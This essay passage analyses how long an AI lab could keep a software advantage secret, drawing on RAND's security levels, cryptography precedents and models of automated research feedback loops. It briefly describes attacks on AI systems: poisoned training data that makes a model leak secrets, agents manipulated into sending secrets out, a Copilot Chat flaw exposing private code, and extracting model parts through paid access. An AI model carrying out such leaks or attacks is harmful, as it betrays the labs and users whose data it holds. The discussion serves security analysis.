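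The report lists 44 ways to obtain an insight, in nine groups. Four groups cover familiar kinds of hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords and finding badly configured databases. The others are attacks on AI systems, manipulation of people, surveillance and interception, physical break-ins, and attacks through suppliers. A 2024 RAND study of model weights had listed 38 of the 44 methods. The report adds six: former employees, conversations designed to draw out information, surveillance from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoned training data that later makes a model copy out secrets.

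The participants thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit some of these weaknesses, including exposed passwords, former employees and compromised open-source software. They worried most about people, particularly employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation or in a conference talk.

These judgements help identify weak points, but they don't show how often methods leak. Most participants were security specialists, and RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research. The framework also covers only theft and leaks, and no security measure can stop a rival from discovering the same method independently.

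### Five levels of protection

RAND proposes five levels of security, each designed for a stronger attacker and each including the measures below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
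| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a lab's own employee | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state support | Separate encryption for each compartment, sensitive systems cut off from the internet |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and state support | Isolated facilities, security clearances, no remote work on protected methods |

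RAND thinks many developers already have the first two security levels. The third resembles what defence contractors do. It may be enough against American competitors, which are more likely to hire a lab's staff than to spy on the scale that a state can. Protecting methods from China or another capable state would require level 4 or 5, and even level 5 doesn't guarantee protection.

The main defence at the higher levels is compartmentalization, dividing a lab's knowledge so that no single person or system holds all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional lab that has a training recipe its competitors lack. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager gets her a summary instead.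 At level 3, the summary passes through a monitored channel. At level 4, two people must also approve its release, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her facility on a storage device.

### What strict secrecy would cost

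At level 4, staff may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They need permission for international travel, must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and go through a security check when they leave a secure area. Level 5 confines all work and conversation about protected methods to approved places, and staff might have to live on site. Nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which seriously hinders AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some of these measures could take years to prepare and might require government help.

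The experts largely agreed that such measures would be costly. They disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it, and RAND gives no estimate of how much research would slow down. If strict security doubles the life of each secret, the multiplier rises only if research keeps more than half its former speed. Suppose a lab's private gains triple its efficiency each year and each gain stays secret for six months, which gives a multiplier of 1.7. If new rules double the life of its secrets but slow its research by 40%, the multiplier rises only to 1.9. A 60% slowdown would reduce it to 1.6. This calculation overstates the benefit of strict security, because a slower lab would also lose ground to its rivals' own discoveries.

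### What cryptographers kept secret

Cryptography shows that an organisation can keep a valuable method secret for decades. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found a way for people to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, GCHQ told its intelligence allies about the method but did not make it public for 24 years.

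GCHQ and its allies had the method to themselves for only a few of those years, until three researchers at MIT, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, found it independently and published it. It became known as RSA, after their initials. A secret efficiency gain would multiply a leader's computing power privately only during a period like those few years. GCHQ had not used the method because it would have been too slow and expensive on the computers of the time. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier argues that the intelligence agencies had the mathematics early but never understood its significance.

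IBM kept a different method to itself for longer. In the early 1970s its researchers designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that the team knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers. The attacker compares the encrypted versions of two messages that differ in a known way. The key cancels out of part of the comparison, so the attacker can follow how the difference changes and eventually deduce the key.

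The IBM team strengthened DES against this attack. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, it kept the reasons for the design secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique. The method was first published in 1990, 16 years after IBM's team knew it. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that they learned of IBM's earlier knowledge only shortly before the book went to the publisher.

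Every step of the DES cipher was published, but not the full method used to design it, so releasing a product doesn't necessarily reveal the secret method behind it. Outsiders did work out several of the design rules by studying the published cipher. A lab that sells access to a model reveals much less than IBM did, because customers see only the outputs.

These cases had several advantages that AI labs lack:

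- **Few people knew.** The IBM team had ten developers and several consultants. By Aschenbrenner's account, thousands of people at AI labs knew theirs.
- **The state was involved.** GCHQ is an intelligence agency, and the NSA advised IBM. Most AI researchers work for private companies without government security clearance.
- **People stayed.** NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* reports that Cocks was still a GCHQ consultant in 2015, whereas AI researchers often move to competitors.
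- **Few outsiders were looking.** Cocks recalled that hardly anyone outside government had a professional interest in cryptography in 1973. Several rich companies now work on the same AI problems at once.

An AI lab could acquire the first three advantages with enough effort and government help, but it couldn't stop its rivals from doing research. GCHQ's vetting also made collaboration easier. Cocks found that colleagues there shared half-finished ideas more readily than academics did. A lab that trusted everyone inside might therefore need fewer internal barriers, though one successful spy would then learn much more.

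Well-known cases also make long secrecy seem more common than it is, because secrets that leaked after a few weeks are less likely to become famous.

### How automated research could prolong secrecy

The arguments about how automation would affect secrecy are not based on data. No one has compared how fast methods spread from largely automated labs and from ordinary ones.

Automation could reduce the number of people who know a secret. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and interpreted the results, a few dozen people might be able to oversee a breakthrough that would now involve hundreds. Competitors couldn't hire the AI systems away, and spies couldn't bribe or blackmail them. This would reduce the human leaks that worried RAND's participants most.

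Automated research would also make it easier to keep work in separate compartments. A lab could give one copy of an AI researcher only the files it needed for a single task, then delete the copy's working record, whereas a person who changes compartments still remembers what they learned in the old one. Bans on travel and remote work would do little harm if most of the researchers were programs in a data centre. If no human needed to see a method in full, the lab could keep it on secured servers and guard it much as it guards model weights.

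This protection is limited because someone, or some copy of the AI system, has to combine results from different compartments. A lab might also train its next model on its own research records, which would put many secrets into the weights that every copy shares. RAND's second security level already includes controls on using protected insights as training data.

A leader could also keep its best model in-house, which would leave outsiders no product to study. If its research were highly automated, it might accept the lost revenue for a few months. Rivals would still learn something if it sold a weaker model trained with the same methods.

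### How automated research could shorten secrecy

The same concentration of knowledge would make a successful theft far worse. As Aschenbrenner warned, a thief could run copies of a stolen automated researcher, which would retain whatever it had learned about the lab's methods in training. A competitor that hires away one employee gains only that person's knowledge. Even ordinary weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. Weights are easier to guard than conversations, so a lab might have fewer leaks but lose nearly all its secrets in one of them.

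AI systems also create new ways for secret methods to leak. A coding assistant trained on a lab's entire codebase might suggest part of a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that allowed attackers to extract source code and passwords from private projects. AI agents with network access could send secrets outside the lab, by mistake or because an attacker had manipulated them.

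When a lab sells access to its models, rivals can distil abilities from the outputs, and attackers can sometimes learn about the model itself. Researchers have used ordinary paid access to recover one component of some OpenAI models, the table that converts words into numbers. Experts in RAND's earlier study of model weights disagreed widely about how much more anyone could extract this way.

The biggest threat to a leader's secrets may be its rivals' automated researchers. A competitor that learned only that a result was possible could have thousands of AI researchers test guesses in parallel about how it was achieved. Rivals might also reach the same ideas more often if their AI researchers had learned from similar data. Testing guesses takes chips, so a leader with a modest share of chips would have the most to fear from rivals with more. GCHQ's experience suggests that independent discovery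 can end an advantage long before anyone leaks the secret.

### Which effect matters more

A simple model shows how leaks and rediscovery interact. Suppose that n people know a method, each has a chance p of leaking it in any month, and rivals rediscover it at a rate of r per month. The method then stays private for an average of

1 / (n × p + r) months

Suppose p is 0.1%, an invented figure, and rivals take six months on average to rediscover a method, as Rethink Priorities estimated for GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it. Suppose also that the leader's private gains would triple its efficiency each year without automation, and that automation makes research five times as fast. The table compares a secret known to 1,000 people with one known to 30.

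| Who has automated research | Private for, 1,000 people | Private multiplier | Private for, 30 people | Private multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.9 months | 1.1 | 5.1 months | 1.6 |
| The leader and its rivals | 0.5 months | 1.3 | 1.2 months | 1.7 |
| Only the leader | 0.9 months | 1.5 | 5.1 months | 10 |

If 30 people knew the secret, a leader that was the only one with automated research would exceed the multiplier of 8.2 that OpenAI needed against the rest of the world in December 2025. If its rivals had equally good automated researchers, the leader would gain almost nothing from automation, because it would speed up their rediscovery of the leader's methods nearly as much as the leader's invention of new ones. Limiting the secret to fewer people would do little to prevent this.

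All these results depend on the assumed rates. If some breakthroughs were much harder to rediscover than GPT-3, the lead they gave would last longer in every row. It matters more whether one lab would have much better automated researchers than its rivals for several months. If so, secrecy could help it greatly, and it would have a strong reason to keep those researchers to itself.

### What auditors and evaluators would reveal

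Outside evaluators could limit a lab's ability to hide a lead, but how much they revealed would depend on what the lab let them see. An evaluator who only tested a model would learn what it could do, but not whether the lab had used better methods or more chips. An evaluator who also knew how much compute went into training might compare the model with another lab's. If the two scored equally and one had taken a fifth of the compute, the evaluator could report a fivefold gap in training efficiency without describing the method behind it.

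Such a comparison would still omit experiments and how efficiently the models run. An evaluator who tested only models intended for release could miss a much stronger one used inside the lab. A security auditor might confirm that a lab's protections worked without learning how valuable the protected methods were. To judge whether a lab with few chips had pulled ahead, outsiders would need access to its internal models, its compute records and some measure of how fast its research was moving.

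Auditors could also leak information. RAND's list of weak points includes suppliers with access to information, and an auditor who visited several labs could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Even if a lab published only the size of an efficiency gain, rivals would still learn that there was something worth looking for. Yet Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend independent security assessments of each compartment at level 4, so even a very secretive lab would have reason to let some outsiders in.

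## Whether automated research would enlarge the lead

When a lab automates its research, every gain in software efficiency lets it run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the software again. A leader with good private methods might pull further ahead this way. But a rival with more chips can do the same with more AI researchers, so the outcome depends on how much each efficiency gain helps produce the next.

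### How the feedback loop works

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the loop with an imaginary lab whose hardware never changes. The lab starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months the lab can run two researchers on the same chips.

Further improvements are harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the number of papers rises only by half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight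 months, so in practice something would have to stop it.

Eth and Davidson measure returns to software research with a parameter, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and software improves at a steady exponential rate. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer. Doublings of software include gains in ability as well as in efficiency. An improvement that makes the AIs doing the research smarter counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

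A loop with r below 1 could still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to quantify the loop in the Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They simulated one lab with a fixed stock of chips, starting when AI systems can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast.

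That is 900 times as much research labour, but they expected software progress to speed up by much less. Researchers working in parallel repeat one another's work, and all of them need chips for experiments. In a simple economic model with Davidson and Houlden's central assumptions, the 30 copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the faster thinking makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined factor of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers implied figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

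They estimated r by starting from data on image classifiers and adjusting the result five times:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Gains from post-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| The scale of hardware no longer grows | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by about 2030 | 1.2 |

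All the adjustments involve judgement, and several are large enough to change the conclusion. Without the first, the central estimate would be about 0.6, so whether it falls above or below 1 depends on how much more useful a more capable AI researcher is than one that takes less computing power to run. The downward adjustment for a fixed scale of hardware is also large, because researchers could no longer look for methods that work only in bigger training runs. Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate.

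They also assumed that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. This range is an input to the simulation, and much of it is guesswork. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10²⁴ operations, while they supposed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10²⁸. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated that AI training could improve by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude before it was as efficient as human learning. They added another 4 to 10 because human learning is far from ideal. For instance, people see little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work.

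Gains of this size would be far larger than any on record. Even the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain was only a little over four orders of magnitude and took 11 years.

From these inputs, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They define a year of progress as the recent yearly gain from chips and software combined, which they take to be about a tenfold increase in effective compute. Three years of progress is therefore a 1,000-fold increase, which would have to come entirely from software. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

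The time needed to train each new model made little difference to the results. In one variant, the lab used some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of making models more capable, and the chance of three years' progress in one year changed by no more than a percentage point.

### Two labs with unequal chips

A simulation of one lab can't show whether a lab with few chips would stay ahead of another with many. A simple two-lab model can illustrate what it would take. It is not a forecast, and it assumes that nothing leaks between the labs. Let A be the amount of research work that a lab's software gets out of each chip, and K the number of chips. Each lab's software then improves at the rate

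growth rate of A = c × (A × K)^p × A^(−q)

A × K is the size of the lab's AI workforce, and c is a constant. The exponent p shows how much a larger workforce helps. At p = 0.5, doubling the workforce makes progress 1.4 times as fast. The exponent q shows how quickly improvements get harder to find, and r = p/q.

Suppose the leader has a quarter of its rival's chips. Its software improves faster than the rival's only if its software lead, which is its private multiplier against that rival, exceeds

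4^(p/(p − q)), or equivalently 4^(r/(r − 1))

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, r is 1.25 and the leader needs software about 1,000 times as good as its rival's. With q = 0.25, r is 2 and a 16-fold lead is enough. If r is 1 or less, no software lead is enough. The table gives the lead needed for three sizes of chip disadvantage.

| r | Rival has 1.5 times the chips | 4 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
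| 1 or less | none is enough | none is enough | none is enough |
| 1.2 | 11 | 4,100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.25 | 7.6 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 16 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 8 | 32 |

These figures are all higher than the break-even multiplier, which is 4 for a leader with a quarter of its rival's chips. At that multiplier, the two labs have the same effective compute and equally large AI workforces. But the leader has already made the easier discoveries, so its workforce improves its software more slowly than the rival's does.

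A leader can therefore have much more effective compute than its rival and still be losing its lead. Suppose r is 1.25, and the leader has a quarter of the rival's chips but software 16 times as good, which gives it four times the rival's effective compute. If the leader's software at first doubles every month, the rival catches up in effective compute after 2.9 months and in software after 4.6 months. By then the leader's software is 47 times better than at the start, so the leader might still do a great deal before the rival overtakes it. If r were 2, both labs would keep accelerating and the leader's software would stay 16 times as good as the rival's.

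When r is below 1, the lab with more chips eventually has the better software. At r = 0.7, a lab with four times its rival's chips ends up with software about 25 times as good, even if its software starts far behind.

If two labs have the same number of chips, any software lead grows when r is above 1. The chip gaps between the leading American labs are small enough for a software lead to matter. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as many chips as Anthropic. If Anthropic's methods had been three times as efficient as OpenAI's, which would be a very large gap between leading labs, Anthropic's lead would have grown only if r was above about 1.6. That threshold is within Davidson and Houlden's range for r but well above their median.

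### The need for experiments

The two-lab model treats research as if it needed only AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden's own equation also includes chips for experiments:

growth rate of S ∝ (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, L is research labour and C is the compute for experiments. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to experiments, λ is below 1 because parallel researchers get in one another's way, and β reflects how improvements get harder to find. The median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2.

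Davidson and Houlden held chips constant, so they did not need to consider a rival with more chips. A lab with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the growth rate of software efficiency is then proportional to S^0.05 × K^0.6, where S is software efficiency and K is the number of chips. A leader with a quarter of its rival's chips would need software about 17 million (4¹²) times as efficient as its rival's to match its rival's growth rate.

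Such an enormous figure mostly shows how weak the loop is when r is only slightly above 1. The exponent of 0.05 means that software a thousand times as good speeds up further progress by only about 40%, while four times the chips speeds it up by 130%. Changing one assumption brings the requirement down to something a lab might conceivably reach:

| Assumption | Software lead needed with a quarter of the chips |
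|---|---|
| Median values, with experiments limited by chips | 17 million |
| Better researchers raise the weight of labour from 0.5 to 0.8 | 37 |
| Better software makes every experiment proportionately cheaper | 11 |

Both alternatives also raise r, to 1.9 and 2.4, because β stays the same. They correspond to two common replies to the worry about scarce compute.

One reply is that very good AI researchers would need fewer experiments. They could choose the most promising ones, run them at a smaller scale, avoid bugs and stop failing runs early. According to Davidson and Houlden, *AI 2027* examined these savings and predicted a 5-fold speed-up from AI systems that match the best human coders, but 417-fold from systems better than any human researcher. The difference suggests that judgement about what to test could save far more compute than fast coding.

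The *AI 2027* team also asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their compute, and the researchers expected to progress only 40% more slowly. If that relationship held for smaller cuts, a lab with a quarter of the experiment compute would be about 26% slower. But those researchers were human. Automated researchers would themselves run on chips, so a shortage would also reduce their number. Even if better judgement made experiments almost unnecessary, a leader with a quarter of the chips would still need software more than four times as good.

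The other reply is that better algorithms let experiments run with less compute. Eth and Davidson point out that past improvements did this for both experiments and training runs, so a lab could keep running them faster on the same chips. This clearly works for an experiment of a fixed kind, such as training a model as good as GPT-3. It works less well if the most informative experiments are about as large as the lab's biggest training runs. Davidson and Houlden note that growing compute hasn't let labs run more experiments of that size, because the biggest runs have grown too. Efficiency gains wouldn't let them run more either if labs used those gains to train better models on all their chips. Post-training is more promising because it depends less on such large experiments.

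Davidson and Houlden also assume that labour can partly substitute for compute, however scarce compute becomes. If useful research instead required a minimum number of experiments, the supply of chips would determine how fast research advanced. A software lead would then help a developer stay ahead only if it reduced the compute each experiment needed.

### Limits to efficiency

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress stops accelerating. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range, this happens after software has improved about 70-fold.

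At r = 1.2, a leader with a quarter of its rival's chips would need a 4,100-fold lead before the loop began, even if experiments took no chips. A 70-fold improvement is far too small to create that lead, and the required lead grows as r falls.

If r starts higher, at 3.6, it stays above 1 for much more of the way, almost three-quarters or about 8 orders of magnitude. At that starting value, a 7-fold lead would be enough at first, again leaving out experiments.

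If both labs reach the same limit, their software ends up equally efficient whatever the starting value, and the lab with more chips then has more effective compute. A software lead is therefore temporary in this simulation, although it could last long enough for the leader to use it.

The obvious way for a leader to extend its lead is to get more chips. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, suggests that a company with a burst of private algorithmic progress could buy up most of the world's AI compute. Its superior products would attract investment, and it could pay more per chip because it would get more useful work out of each one. He also mentions lobbying for favourable rules and sabotaging rivals. The two-lab model leaves all this out because it holds each lab's chips fixed.

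A leader might not be able to buy much more computing power within a few months. New chips take months to install, and rivals already own or have contracted for many of them. A leader could more quickly rent chips that are already running, as Anthropic did when it took over Colossus 1, but only if their owners were willing. Google, for example, might prefer to keep its chips for DeepMind.

### A six-month lead against ten times the chips

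Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed the advantage a short lead would give in the comments on Davidson's post. Davidson estimated that if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would amount to about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. He thought this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast.

The estimate depends on that very fast scenario. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of progress faster than the central forecast in *AI 2027* at only about 20%. If the loop instead compressed three years of progress into one, a six-month lead would be equivalent to having about 30 times as much computing power.

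Kokotajlo wanted to defend a bolder claim than Davidson's, that even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world economically. He imagined Israel six months ahead with 5% of the world's compute, and the United States with more than ten times as much compute as Israel. He withdrew the example in the same comment because he thought the United States "would actually catch up pretty fast with that compute advantage".

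This concession is notable because Kokotajlo has argued for years that short leads can be decisive. It also fits the two-lab model at Forethought's median of r = 1.2. At that value, a leader with a tenth of its rival's chips needs a million-fold software lead, which is the six orders of magnitude Davidson estimated. With the same software lead and slightly fewer chips, it would fall behind. At r = 2, a 100-fold lead would be enough, and Kokotajlo would have had no reason to concede. The comparison is loose because Davidson was estimating effective compute, while the model measures research work per chip.

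Kokotajlo replaced the example with one in which Israel already has superintelligence and the United States needs six more months to get it. He called this setup unlikely but thought Israel would probably win. The new example avoids the question of chips because it assumes the United States will take six months to catch up, however much computing power it has.

They also disagreed at first about how fast a follower could copy the leader's technology. Kokotajlo again assumed that leaks and copying would stay at human speed, but Davidson replied that followers would have AI systems too. Kokotajlo then agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as the leader's research if followers had similarly capable AI, but not if they were six months behind.

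### How strong the loop is now

The loop's current strength is easier to study than its strength after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues represent AI progress as a network of causes and effects and measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an effect when its cause rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop shows whether it sustains itself. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in software eventually leads to a further improvement of more than 1%. From a rough calculation, they concluded in September 2026 that the loops were not yet strong enough to make progress accelerate, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

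That result is compatible with Forethought's median of r = 1.2, which applies to a lab where AI systems do all the research. In a lab where people still do part of it, better AI adds less to total research labour. At r = 1.2, a 1% improvement in AI would have to raise that total by at least 0.83% for the loop to sustain itself.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind this figure, so it isn't an independent measurement. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

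These two findings are easy to reconcile. If the 26% is a share of staff time, and Claude's part now takes no human time, the same staff can do at most 1.35 times as much work while people still have to do the other 74%. The limit rises to 2 times when AI systems take over half the work, and to 10 times when they take over 90%. Most of the speed-up would therefore come as labs approach full automation, and a lab that got there a few months before its rivals could be much faster than them during those months, even if they had all automated similar shares of their work shortly before.

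Weaker AI systems will also have made some of the easier improvements by then, which would lower r. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model with gradual automation and still expected more than three years of progress in a single year.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that AI systems might improve more at the narrow tasks labs use to measure AI research than at broader, economically valuable work. A leader could then have a large measured advantage in automated research but only a modest one in the products it sells. That would limit the revenue it could use to buy the chips it lacks.
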